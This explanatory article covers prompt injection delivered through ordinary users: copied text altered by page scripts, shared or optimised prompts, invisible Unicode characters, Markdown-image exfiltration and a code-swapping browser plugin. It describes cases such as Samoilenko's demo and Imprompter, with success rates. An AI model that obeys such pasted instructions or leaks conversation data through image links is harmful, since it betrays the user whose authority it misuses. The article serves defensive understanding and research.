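# Attacks that use ordinary users of language models to deliver malicious input

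## How an attacker's text ends up in a user's own message

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions that the person or company it serves did not intend. Usually the attacker types that text into the model or puts it somewhere the model will read it, but an ordinary user can also unknowingly give it to the model.

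Suppose a user reading about a medical condition copies a paragraph from a website, pastes it into a chatbot and asks for a simpler version. The copied text includes a sentence that the website's owner hid from readers of the page, and it tells the model to do something for the owner. The sentence may be visible in the chat box after pasting, but the user has just read the paragraph and has little reason to read it again. When the user presses "send", the model receives the owner's instruction as part of the user's message.

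### Prompts, roles and agents

A language model responds to a text, called the prompt, by producing more text. In a chatbot, the program that runs the chat builds the prompt by combining the user's latest question with instructions from the company behind the service, the conversation so far, and any relevant documents or search results. The model processes all of this as one sequence, and the maximum length of that sequence is called the context window.

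Each part of the sequence has a role, a label that indicates where a message came from and how much authority it has. System messages come from the company and set the rules of the service. User messages come from the person using the service. Tool messages contain what other software returns, such as a web page or the contents of an inbox. Developers intend system messages to have the most authority, followed by user messages and then tool messages. A role identifies the channel through which text arrived, but not its provenance, which is the record of who wrote it and how it reached the model. If a user pastes in a stranger's paragraph, it gets the user role like the rest of the message.

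An agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by browsing, sending mail or running code. A chatbot that follows a stranger's instruction may give a wrong or slanted answer, while an agent may also send an email.

### Direct and indirect injection

The name "prompt injection" comes from SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Rossi, Michel and colleagues, 2024) traces the discovery of prompt injection to May 2022, though it mentions competing claims. Researchers at Preamble, an AI safety company, found the weakness in OpenAI's GPT-3 and reported it privately. A much wider audience learned of it that September, when Riley Goodside posted a demonstration on Twitter.

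In the early cases, the attacker was the user, which is called direct injection. According to *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026), direct injection works because the user's message and the company's instructions sit in the same sequence in the context window, so a well-crafted message can override the instructions. The attacker may try to give the model a new persona without restrictions, tell it to disregard what came before, or make it reveal the confidential system prompt. These attacks mostly threaten the company that runs the service.

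Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect injection, in which an attacker places text in material that the system retrieves, such as a web page or an email. The user is then the victim rather than the attacker. They tested Bing Chat in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, where it could read the open page, and found that instructions on the page could steer the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The weakness has outlasted that product, and *ContextLure* (2026) starts from the observation that models may give external text the same priority as instructions from the user or the system.

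### User-driven injection

Greshake and colleagues divided the ways of getting an injection to a model into four categories. In passive delivery, the attacker puts the text on a public page, perhaps pushes the page up the search rankings, and waits for a model to retrieve it. In active delivery, the attacker sends the text, for instance in an email that an assistant will process on arrival. In user-driven injection, which they thought might be simpler than either, the attacker tricks users into entering the malicious prompt themselves. The last category, hidden injection, covers encoded prompts, text inside images, and short instructions that make the model fetch longer ones from elsewhere. These methods disguise an injection more than they deliver it, and an attacker can combine them with any of the other three, for example by tricking a user into pasting an encoded prompt.

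Greshake and colleagues described two forms of user-driven injection. In the first, a website alters the text that a user copies, and the user pastes the altered version into ChatGPT along with a question. They cited a recent working exploit of this kind. In the second, the attacker uses social engineering, persuading users to try a prompt by promising a surprising answer. The instructions in the prompt can be in a language that the user does not read. They presented the second form as a possibility and cited no case of it.

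Altered text contains something the user did not choose to copy, so comparing the pasted text with the original page would reveal the change. That check does not work for a shared prompt, which arrives exactly as the user saw it. The user could notice the attack only by understanding the prompt's instructions.

Rossi and colleagues kept the category in their survey but narrowed it. They reviewed academic papers that had appeared by September 2023, along with forums and blogs, and sorted seventeen variations of prompt injection into six direct and four indirect classes. They define user-driven injection, one of the indirect classes, as the sharing of seemingly innocent prompts that unwary users copy and paste into a model. This definition no longer covers text that changes when it is copied.

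They also chose not to test it. They avoided the indirect classes for ethical reasons, since a test would have meant experimenting on people who did not know what the prompt was for. Anyone who wants to measure how often people would fall for such a prompt faces the same difficulty. The researchers advise users to treat a copied prompt like a script found online, which nobody should run without knowing roughly what each line does, and to check that every instruction makes sense for the task. This advice is sound for a prompt in plain language, but it helps little if the user cannot read the prompt's language, and not at all if the user does not know that the copied text contains instructions.

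In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) still use all four of the 2023 categories to study models that write industrial documents such as safety data sheets. Their example of user-driven injection is an instructor who puts an odd instruction in white text in an assignment description to catch students who use a language model. Their 3,000 trials cover only passive and active delivery, which they judged most likely in industry. The active trials resemble pasting in one respect, because the instruction was at the end of the prompt itself. It succeeded in 73.2% of those trials, compared with 57.0% when it was somewhere in a source document.

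### Three conditions

These attacks differ from other prompt injections in that the attacker writes the payload and the user delivers it without knowing what it will do. The payload is the part of the delivered text that serves the attacker.

The last condition concerns the payload's effect, so it can be met even when the user can see the payload. Suppose a user finds a jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model drop its safety rules, on a forum and pastes it in to get an answer that the model would otherwise refuse. This is direct injection because the user knows what the prompt is for, even though someone else wrote it. If the prompt also tells the model to send the conversation to the prompt's author, and the user mistakes that line for part of the jailbreak, the user becomes a victim even though the payload was visible.

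*ContextLure* describes a related attack in which the user never handles the malicious message. The attacker secretly reads a harmless conversation between a user and an agent and picks out a detail, such as a money transfer that did not go through. The attacker later plants a message in a web page, an email or a tool's output, citing that detail so that an unauthorised transfer looks like a continuation of the user's own business.

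*An Empirical Study of Privacy Leakage Chains via Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a victim who has a chatbot, a browser and a search engine, and an attacker who has a blog that the search engine may recommend. The attacker does not control the victim's account, the victim's prompt or the chatbot, and therefore has to write a page that looks safe and useful to the victim but makes the chatbot pursue another objective when it processes the page. Without an injection, the chatbot carries out only the victim's objective. If the injection succeeds, it also carries out the attacker's, so the victim can still receive the requested summary or answer and may not notice anything wrong.

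Without access to the victim's account, the attacker must guess what the victim will ask about the page. Many commercial chatbots also classify the attacker's objective as harmful, so the page needs some of the persuasion used in jailbreaks. The user counts as having delivered the payload if they paste the page into the chatbot or give it the page's address. If the chatbot finds the page through its own search, the attack is an ordinary indirect injection.

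### Injection by accident

Security guidance for developers also covers users who inject prompts by accident. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first on its list of risks for language model applications. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* defines direct injection as user input that alters the model's behaviour in unintended ways, whether the input is intentional or unintentional. In its example of unintentional injection, a company puts an instruction into a job description to identify applications written with AI. An applicant who doesn't know about the instruction uses a language model to improve a résumé and triggers the detection. OWASP does not explain how the job description reaches the model, but an applicant who wants a tailored résumé would naturally paste it in.

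The example clearly meets two of the three conditions, because the applicant delivers the text and does not know what it will do. But the author is an employer enforcing a hiring policy, much like the instructor with the white text, and "attacker" is a strong word for either of them. Both cases are best taken as evidence of a method that a thief could also use. An author with no access to someone's chatbot can put an instruction in a document, rely on the reader to pass it to the chatbot, and have the model act against the reader's interest.

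The sources classify such cases differently. OWASP puts unintentional input by a user under direct injection because it classifies by the channel the text arrives through, whereas Rossi and colleagues put user-driven injection under indirect because the text's author is outside the conversation. In OWASP's example of indirect injection, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model insert an image link that leaks the private conversation. This is exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. If the user had pasted the page's text instead, the same attack would count as direct injection under OWASP's classification.

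User-driven injection reaches the model in the user's own message, as a direct injection does, but it harms the user, as an indirect one does. A developer who plans for only one of these types is likely to miss part of the attack. A filter that screens only retrieved pages doesn't check text that the user pastes in, and a defence designed against malicious users looks for bad intent that this user doesn't have.

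OWASP (2026) replaced its 2025 list of the top ten LLM risks in August. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection kept first place, and the definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious actors. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement, since prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to security teams working hard to hold it off, so that few clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the incident count cannot confirm it. Injections that users paste may also go unrecorded because they look like something the user asked for in a conversation log.

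### Five routes

An attacker's text can pass through a user's hands in five main ways.

- **Copying:** the user copies a passage from a page, or a prompt that someone has recommended, and pastes it into a chat.
- **Pre-filled links:** the user clicks a web address that opens an AI assistant with a prompt already entered, and sometimes already sent.
- **Saved memories:** the user's click or paste puts an instruction into assistant memory, the facts and instructions that an assistant keeps from one conversation to the next.
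- **Uploads:** the user gives the model a file or an image containing text that the user has overlooked or cannot see.
- **Things handed to an agent:** the user sends an agent to a web page, an offer or an add-on, and the agent processes the attacker's text with whatever access the user has granted it.

When a user pastes copied text or opens a pre-filled link, the payload becomes part of the user's own message, under the user role. A page that an agent opens normally reaches the model as a tool message, which should carry less authority, although the agent can do more damage if it follows the instruction anyway. Uploads are harder to classify because products differ in how they pass a file to the model. A saved memory can reappear weeks later in an unrelated conversation, when the user may no longer remember the click or paste that created it.

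## Why a model treats pasted text as the user's wish

A chatbot treats a stranger's pasted text as having the user's authority because the program around the model puts that text and the user's words into the same message. The attacker does not need to break into any system or get the user to do anything unusual.

### From the chat box to the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, describes the format that the models receive. A conversation is a list of messages, each with a content field for the text and a role field for its source. The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it. Besides the system, user and tool roles, OpenAI has a developer role for the business that builds a product on one of its models, and an assistant role for the model's own replies.

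In the earlier example, a user pastes a paragraph about a medical condition and asks for a simpler version. The application receives the request and the paragraph as one string. It puts the string in the content field of a new message, sets the role to "user", and adds the message to the list after the company's instructions and any earlier turns. It then converts the whole list into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, with markers that show where each message begins and which role it has. The model generates its reply from this sequence, one token at a time.

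Let t stand for the user's own words and a for the attacker's text. The content of the message is then

U = t + a,

where the plus sign means that one text follows the other. The application stores the message as the pair (user, U). The label applies to the whole of U, so every token of a has the label "user", just as every token of t does. Nothing in the pair records that a came from the clipboard, let alone who wrote the page it came from. An application could keep such a record by marking pasted passages before it sends them, and OpenAI's format has a separate type of content for untrusted text that developers can use where it is available. If the application does not do this, the provenance of a is lost before the model processes anything.

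This loss limits what any model can do. A language model assigns a probability P(y | C, U) to each possible reply y, given the user's message U and everything that comes before it, C. Suppose two users, Anna and Ben, have had identical conversations so far. Anna types the whole of U herself and wants everything in it done. Ben types only t and pastes a without reading it. The application sends the same U for both of them, so P(y | C, U) is also the same, and the model is exactly as likely to carry out a for Ben as for Anna. Further training changes these probabilities, but they will still be equal for both users because the inputs are identical.

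Training can still teach a model to guess from the content of U who wrote each part. For example, if a medical paragraph ends with a sentence addressed to language models, the user probably did not write that sentence. But the guess relies on style and context, and the attacker chooses the style and can often predict the context.

### The same instruction in three places

To see how the routes differ, suppose a harmless test instruction tells the model to end its reply with the word "heron".

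In the first case, someone playing the attacker types the instruction into a shop's chatbot, which the shop has told to write in a fixed format. In the second, an honest user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains the instruction, and the assistant's browsing tool fetches the page. In the third, the honest user pastes the text of that page into the chat with the same request.

Sometimes the attack does not need the user to deliver anything. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) mentions attackers who send calendar invitations that contain a prompt. The text stays in the calendar until the assistant retrieves it while helping the user with something else. Security researchers call an attack "zero-click" when the victim does not have to open or click anything. The table adds this as a fourth case. Its authority column follows OpenAI's 2025 rules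 for plain text without quotation marks.

| Case | Author | Sender | Role label | Default authority | Victim of a malicious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker types the instruction | Attacker | Attacker | User | User's | Company running the chatbot |
| Assistant fetches the page | Attacker | Browsing tool | Tool | None | User |
| Honest user pastes the page | Attacker | User | User | User's | User |
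| Attacker sends an invitation | Attacker | Calendar tool | Tool | None | User |

A page has the same words and the same author whether it is fetched or pasted, and the user is equally unaware of the instruction in it. But pasting gives the instruction the user's authority, while in a fetched page it has none. An honest user who pastes the page therefore has the same role and authority in the model's input as an attacker who types the instruction. The sender and the victim differ, but the input shows only that a user sent the message, not who that user is or whom the instruction would harm.

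The user's authority is also enough for many attacks. Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as separate steps, and point out that injection may be enough if the text asks for something the model would do anyway. An assistant with access to a user's mail will normally forward a message when the user asks. A pasted instruction to forward a message looks like a request from the user, so the attacker may not need a jailbreak.

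### Definitions that assume a hostile user

Brodt and colleagues' definition of direct injection requires the user to manipulate the model deliberately for personal gain, and their definition of indirect injection requires the application to retrieve the attacker's text. User-driven injection meets neither definition, because the user pastes the text without intending to manipulate the model, and the application retrieves nothing.

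Their broader idea of "initial access" can include this case. This stage begins when the attacker acts to inject a prompt and ends when the text enters the application's context, and a user's clipboard could be part of that path. The gap comes from the distinction between direct and indirect injection, which combines the user's intentions with the channel the text arrives through. The two usually go together, since hostile users type their attacks and honest users have hostile text fetched for them, but an honest user who pastes an attacker's text enters it directly without meaning any harm.

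The comparison with SQL injection has a similar weakness. SQL injection works because a program mixes commands with data, and programmers can prevent it by sending the two separately. Brodt and colleagues trace prompt injection to a lack of separation between instructions and user input, but they also cite a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection is not SQL injection. Pasted text weakens the comparison further, because even if an application could perfectly separate the company's instructions from the user's input, t and a would both be in the user's input.

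*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, puts prompt injection in a more suitable category, "confused deputy" attacks, in which a program with legitimate authority uses it for someone who has none. The survey links this category to several entries in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of software flaws maintained by the non-profit MITRE, including CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection itself. An attack can fit the category whether or not the user is hostile, and whichever channel the text came through. In user-driven injection, the model is the deputy, and it misuses the authority of the person who pasted the text.

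### What a ranking of roles can settle

Model developers have responded to prompt injection mainly by ranking the sources of instructions. OpenAI calls its ranking the chain of command. Root rules come first. They are fixed in the *Model Spec*, and no message can override them. System messages come next, then developer messages, then user messages. Guidelines come last and are defaults that a user can override even implicitly. Tool messages, the model's own earlier replies and quoted text have no authority of their own. When two instructions conflict, the model is supposed to follow the higher-ranked one.

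Developers train models to respect such a ranking, an approach known as instruction-hierarchy training. The model trains on conversations that contain instructions of different ranks and learns to follow a lower-ranked instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The training rewards the assistant for reporting what the message contains and forwarding nothing.

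In that example the model can use the labels to tell the two apart, because the user's request is in a user message and the attacker's instruction is in a tool message. In a pasted message both have the label "user", so they rank equally. Under OpenAI's rule for conflicts within a rank, an instruction in a later message supersedes an earlier one, but this rule does not apply when the request and the attacker's instruction are in the same message.

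The rule could even favour the attacker. If a user asks for a summary of an article and then pastes the article in a separate message, the attacker's text is in the later message. A model that applied the rule mechanically would let that text replace the user's request. OpenAI also tells its models to consider the intent behind an instruction, which should prevent this in obvious cases, but this safeguard relies on the model's reading of the situation and the ranking adds nothing to it.

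Other parts of the *Model Spec* make the model more inclined to comply. OpenAI wants its models to interpret requests helpfully, to assume positive intent, and to refuse only when the chain of command requires it. These are reasonable ways to treat a person asking for help, but the model treats a payload in the user's message the same way if it looks like an ordinary request.

### Developers' rules for text that a user passes on

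OpenAI's main rule for other people's text depends on how the text is marked. In the 2025 edition, text in quotation marks or in a data format such as JSON or XML has no authority by default, and neither do images, file attachments and tool outputs. The model should treat any instructions inside them as information. One of OpenAI's examples is a spam filter that receives a comment, in quotation marks, advertising a cryptocurrency. The comment includes a note to language models that it is definitely not spam, but the filter should still classify it as spam.

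Under this rule, quotation marks around the pasted text would take away its authority. But few people add them when they paste something into a chat, and because the marks are ordinary characters in the same string, an attacker can include a closing quotation mark in the text and continue as if the user were speaking again. Data formats such as JSON and XML prevent this through escaping, which replaces such characters with codes. Software can do that reliably, but a person typing into a chat box will not. By default, an instruction has the user's authority if it is pasted as plain text, but none if it is in an attached file.

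OpenAI has a further rule for untrusted text that a user includes in a message without separating it from their own words. The model should try to infer where the text begins and ends and treat it as if it were in quotation marks. OpenAI considers this especially important when the user may not have noticed instructions in the text, for instance because the message is long, or when following them could have irreversible effects. In those cases the model should ask before proceeding, if it can.

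To illustrate the problem, the document describes a user who wants to send colleagues a summary of an article on productivity. The pasted article ends with a postscript asking the assistant to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward any it finds to an outside address. In the response OpenAI approves of, the assistant drafts the summary, points out the postscript, and sends nothing until the user says whether they want this done or whether the request came along with the copied text.

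This response is sensible, but the example is easy. The postscript has nothing to do with the article, it asks for sensitive data, and the action would be hard to undo. A subtler payload might tell the model to describe one brand of planning software more favourably than the others. That would fit an article about productivity and involve no action for the user to confirm. The model should still treat the line as quoted text, but it has far less evidence that the line came from someone other than the user.

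OpenAI has since revised the document, most recently on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to go beyond their specific instructions and understand people's intentions. This should help with pasted text, because Ben's intention differs from the literal content of his message. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the changes include an update to the chain of command. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), compared the old and new texts and judged the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He also notes that the new text treats manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk, whereas the 2025 edition treated it as one way a model might come to pursue the wrong goal. His judgement of the chain of command is about the ranking as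 a whole, so it gives some reason to think that the treatment of pasted text is similar, though the wording may have changed.

In one of the changes, OpenAI moved the duty to control side effects, such as sent emails and deleted files, from the root level to the user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but passes on an assessment by Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. The change could still matter for pasted text, because a payload that the model mistakes for the user's own words could include a statement waiving the duty on the user's behalf.

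Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies more on judgement than on detailed rules. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company says it hopes Claude will understand its situation well enough to construct any rules that Anthropic might have written. It names the "principals" whose interests Claude has to balance when it helps: Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. A stranger who wrote a pasted paragraph is not a principal, so Claude has a clear reason not to obey the stranger, whichever message contains the paragraph. But Claude, like OpenAI's models, has to work out which sentences the stranger wrote.

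### When the user wants the pasted instruction followed

A model could avoid the problem by refusing to follow any instruction that seems to come from pasted text, but it would be much less useful. People paste in an exam question to get it answered, an editor's comments to have the changes made, or a colleague's prompt to run it. OpenAI notes that a user might paste an error message or failing code without adding any request. In such a message t is empty, and the model has to infer the whole task from text that the user probably did not write.

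Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* quotes OpenAI's May 2024 rule that models should not follow instructions in quoted text unless explicit instructions outside that text override the ban. By October 2025 OpenAI also recognised implicit permission. For example, a user who asks a coding assistant to add a feature expects it to follow the project's instruction files, even if the request does not mention them.

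Permission can also cover only some of the pasted instructions. In another of OpenAI's examples, a shop passes its chatbot a customer's quoted preferences and tells it to adapt its style to them but ignore anything that affects the substance of its replies. The preferences include a polite closing phrase and a demand for shipping discounts. The chatbot should use the phrase and refuse the discount. If it always followed pasted instructions, or always ignored them, it would get one of these wrong.

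A small calculation shows when it makes sense to follow, ignore or ask. Let q be the probability that the user wants a carried out, judged from everything the model can see. Let H be the harm if the model follows an unwanted instruction, L the loss if it ignores a wanted one, and c the cost of asking the user. The expected costs are

- (1 − q)H for following the instruction,
- qL for ignoring it,
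- c for asking.

Suppose that 99 in 100 users who send a certain kind of message want the pasted instruction followed. Suppose also that the user loses one minute if the model ignores a wanted instruction and a fifth of a minute if it asks first. If the instruction concerns formatting, following it against the user's wishes might also waste a minute. The expected loss from following is then 0.01 minutes, compared with 0.2 for asking and 0.99 for ignoring, so the model should follow it. If the instruction is to forward private email, a mistake might be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes. The expected loss from following is then 10 minutes, so the model should ask, even though almost every user would say yes.

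The figures are invented, but the result resembles OpenAI's advice on instructions in tool outputs. The model should ignore instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask about those that may be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise it should make its best guess and tell the user plainly what it assumed.

The calculation treats q as a fact about users, but an attacker will write a so that the instruction seems wanted and its consequences seem small. It also assumes that the user reads the question and answers it correctly. OpenAI warns that frequent requests to confirm trivial actions could teach users to approve everything. The calculation should therefore include the risk that asking now makes users less attentive to later questions, one of which may concern a real attack.

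These difficulties also affect defences outside the model. Some systems are designed to trust the user's prompt and guard against all other input, so they also trust any text the user pastes into the prompt.

### How closely models keep to the rules

A developer's published rules describe how its models are meant to behave, which doesn't always match how they do behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledged in October 2026 that its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated *Model Spec*. The 2025 edition contained a similar admission.

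*SpecEval* (2025) measured such shortfalls in 16 models from six developers. It took more than 100 statements about behaviour from the developers' published guidelines and generated prompts designed to bring out each behaviour. Language models then judged whether the responses complied. The study found gaps of up to 20% in the consistency between the guidelines, the responses and the judgements. This is good evidence that a written rule does not guarantee the behaviour. The results don't show how often models follow pasted instructions, since a model could do well on tone and honesty and still act on a stray line in a user's message. Using models as judges also introduces errors.

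OpenAI has since built a test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents as a measure of how well models follow the company's *Model Spec*. That document covers honesty, style and much else besides conflicting instructions, so an overall score would have the same limitation. For pasted text, the score on the rule about unmarked passages would be the useful one.

The trials by Watson and colleagues with industrial documents come closer to measuring the effect of pasting. Instructions at the end of the prompt succeeded more often than instructions inside a source document, as one would expect if models give more weight to text that seems to come from the user. But the end of a prompt is also a prominent position, so the trials don't show how much of the difference was due to position and how much to apparent authorship.

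An experiment could isolate the effect of the role label by changing only the label and keeping the text and its position fixed. It would need both users who want the pasted instruction carried out and users who do not. The researchers could report how often the model follows unwanted instructions and how often it ignores wanted ones. If they reported only the first figure, a model that ignored every pasted instruction would get a perfect score, even though it would fail a user who pastes in an editor's comments and wants the changes made.

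## Copied text, shared prompts and suggested replies

Browsers let a web page run a script when a visitor copies text, and the script can put different text on the clipboard from what the visitor highlighted. Publishers use this to add a credit line to quotations, and an attacker can use it to add an instruction for a language model.

### What a page can do to copied text

In early 2023 the software engineer Roman Samoilenko built a website to demonstrate what he called "copied prompt injection" in *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*. When a visitor copied text, the page's script intercepted the copy event, added a prompt for ChatGPT to the selected text and wrote both to the clipboard. The page itself did not change, so a visitor who checked it would have seen only the passage they meant to copy.

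Samoilenko pointed out that an attacker can also do without the script and hide the prompt in the passage, for example in white or tiny letters.

With both methods, the extra sentence is visible after pasting, because chat boxes generally discard a page's colours and font sizes. Samoilenko's first piece of advice was to look over copied text before using it, but few people will do that with a long contract they are pasting in to avoid reading.

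Invisible characters can defeat the check even in a short passage. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes some characters with no visible shape. One group, the tag characters, has a counterpart for each ordinary Latin letter, so an attacker can write a whole sentence with them. Most programs don't display these characters, but the application still sends them to the model. Whether the model can interpret them depends on the model and on whether the application removes them first. Removing every invisible character would break some emoji and some text in scripts such as Persian.

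### How an image address carried a conversation out

Samoilenko's payload used the way ChatGPT's web page displayed images. ChatGPT writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, in which a web address can be used to insert an image. When a reply contained such an address, the user's browser fetched the image from the server at that address. A web address can have extra data attached to the end, and the server receives that data as part of the request.

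The added prompt instructed ChatGPT to end its reply with an image from Samoilenko's server and to attach material from the chat to the image's address. The image was a single transparent pixel, so the user saw nothing unusual. The browser sent the data as soon as it tried to display the reply, without the user clicking anything. In one trial, the server received code that ChatGPT had just corrected, including a made-up password.

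A longer version of the prompt included an instruction to add the same image to every later reply, each time with the user's latest message attached. After pasting it once, Samoilenko asked ChatGPT about the world's tallest building and the first president of the United States, and his server received both questions.

He reported that ChatGPT's replies varied between attempts and that the prompts sometimes failed. The outcome also depended on the earlier conversation, the prompt's position in the copied text and how the user phrased later messages. Earlier messages and code were fairly easy to extract, but he found it very difficult to make ChatGPT pick out passwords or access keys on request. When the service was slow, the user might notice the strange text as it appeared. The demonstration showed that the attack could work, but he gave no success rate.

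Samoilenko thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from including any Markdown images in its replies. The developer Simon Willison (2023), who publicised the attack that April, later added a note that OpenAI had "finally started mitigating this in December 2023". That was eight months after his post, and "started" suggests a partial fix. Blocking images would also close off only one way to leak chat data. In other examples, Samoilenko's pasted prompts made ChatGPT add an advertisement or a phishing link, and a link can also carry chat data if the user clicks it.

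### Pasting commands into a computer

Attackers were exploiting the clipboard long before chatbots. *Attack Techniques*, a post on text/plain, a Microsoft security specialist's blog, describes web pages that silently copy a command to the visitor's clipboard and then ask the visitor to run it. The visitor might paste it into a terminal (a window for typing commands to the computer) or into the Windows Run box, which opens with a two-key shortcut. Many of these pages pretend to check that the visitor is human. Security companies call the technique ClickFix.

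In an older version of this attack, more than a decade ago, attackers persuaded people to paste a script into their browser's address bar. The script could then access their Facebook accounts and spread to their friends. Browser makers responded by removing the prefix that makes pasted text run as a script, and some browsers and terminals now warn people before they paste.

Attacks in which the victim pastes a malicious command into a computer resemble copied prompt injection, because in both the victim enters the attacker's text somewhere the attacker could not. But a computer runs a pasted command as written, whereas a model may follow a pasted prompt incorrectly or not at all. A command can also take over the whole machine, while a prompt can affect only what the assistant has access to, which for ChatGPT in early 2023 was mostly the current chat.

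The prompt is easier for the attacker in one respect. With a fake human check, the attacker has to persuade the visitor to open an unfamiliar window and paste something into it. No persuasion is needed when someone copies an article to have it summarised, because they already intend to paste it into a chatbot.

When a user copies text from a web page on Windows, Chromium, which Google Chrome is built on, also puts the page's address on the clipboard in a separate format. Firefox uses a similar format. A desktop chat program could read that address and mark the text as coming from the web, but it couldn't tell from the address which words a script had added.

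### Prompts that people recommend to each other

Altering the clipboard works only on people who visit the attacker's page. A prompt that looks useful can spread much more widely, because people trade prompts on marketplaces, forums and social media. Users can check a prompt written in plain language before using it, but *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could remove that protection.

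They imagine a job applicant who wants help with a cover letter and finds a marketplace prompt that promises to polish it. The prompt is a jumble of symbols and word fragments in several languages. The applicant pastes it into a chat that contains the letter, gets an empty reply and moves on to another prompt. But the model has picked out the applicant's name and contact details and put them in the address of an invisible image on the attacker's server. Samoilenko's attack sent data out the same way.

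A computer search produces the jumble. Let Cᵢ be one of a set of sample conversations, yᵢ the image link that the attacker wants the model to write for it, and a the prompt. The search looks for a single a that makes the sum

Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | Cᵢ, a)

as large as possible, so that the same prompt works in many different conversations. It starts from a readable instruction. At each step it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would affect the output, to suggest replacements for individual tokens, and it keeps the replacements that work best. Fu and colleagues gave extra weight to the link's syntax, because a browser cannot load a malformed link, and added constraints that push the prompt away from readable text. Most searches took less than a day.

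Calculating gradients requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The researchers therefore ran the search on freely available models from the makers of two chatbots, Mistral's LeChat and the Chinese service ChatGLM, and then tried the resulting prompts on the chatbots. They did not know exactly which models the chatbots ran. The attack requires a public model that is similar enough to the target, and not every commercial model has one.

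The researchers used perplexity, a score that rises as a model finds a text harder to predict, to measure how unreadable the prompts were. Ordinary prose scored below 10 on their scale. A handwritten instruction to leak personal data scored 110, and the prompt they used against LeChat scored 7,489.

The test of personal data leaks used 25 real conversations about jobs, visas and other applications, with invented details replacing those removed for privacy. The conversations contained an average of 7.4 personal details each. Each prompt was tried once on each conversation.

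| Chatbot | Prompt | Valid link | Precision | Recall | Share of all details leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeChat | Optimised | 100% | 70.4% | 41.2% | about 41% |
| LeChat | Readable | 44% | 80.2% | 48.2% | about 21% |
| ChatGLM | Optimised, first version | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGLM | Optimised, second version | 92% | 34.7% | 63.0% | about 58% |
| ChatGLM | Readable | 40% | 89.1% | 48.1% | about 19% |

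Precision is the share of leaked terms that were personal details, and recall is the share of the personal details that leaked. Fu and colleagues calculated both only for replies with a valid link. The last column is a rough estimate, recall multiplied by the share of valid links.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of nearly 80%. This appears to be a precision figure, and it is closer to the 79.8% measured on the freely available Mistral model than to the 70.4% measured on LeChat. Recall, the share of personal details that the attacker receives, matters more to a victim. At 41%, the attacker would receive about three details from an average conversation, and a name, an address and a telephone number are enough to identify someone.

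When the readable prompts worked, they leaked data at least as accurately as the optimised ones. Optimising the prompts mainly made the attack more reliable, by getting the chatbot to write a valid link more than twice as often. However, the first optimised prompt for ChatGLM almost always produced a valid link without leaking any data, because the link only ever sent a term from the prompt itself.

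These results are for 2024 models. Willison (2024) reports in *This prompt can make an AI chatbot identify and extract personal details* that Mistral has since locked down Markdown images in LeChat. That change stops the images from being used to send data out, but it doesn't show whether the model would still obey the prompt. No retest on current models appears to have been published, and newer models could be harder to steer with such text or better at following it.

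Fu and colleagues also did not test whether anyone would paste such a prompt. Willison thinks people are easier to trick when a prompt's purpose is unclear. That seems right for people who already trust the source, but a jumble of symbols may put others off. A long, readable template with one malicious line in the middle might fool more of them, and an attacker could write it without an optimiser.

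### Code that changes as it leaves the chat

Copying from a chatbot into a program can also put a user at risk. Ryu, Chung and colleagues' *Beware EviLLM* (2026) describes a browser plugin they built that swaps the code in ChatGPT's reply for a version with security flaws. In their scenario, the attacker gets the victim to install the plugin, perhaps by disguising it as something useful or by taking over a plugin that people already have.

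When the user asks for code, the plugin sends the request to ChatGPT unchanged and sends a copy to the attacker's server, where a small model, Llama 3.2, receives it with instructions to include a flaw. The user sees ChatGPT's reply, but when they press the "copy code" button, the plugin puts the flawed version on the clipboard.

The plugin makes the swap only when each reply contains exactly one piece of code in a given language. Otherwise it leaves ChatGPT's code unchanged. This makes the attack harder to notice but limits it to fairly simple requests.

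Ryu and colleagues tested the plugin on 13 people, who used ChatGPT to write two short programs, one to store website comments in a database and one to encrypt and decrypt text. Ten of the 13 submitted code with both flaws. One participant noticed that the pasted code was wrong and submitted clean code, but assumed that the clipboard still held a previous participant's work.

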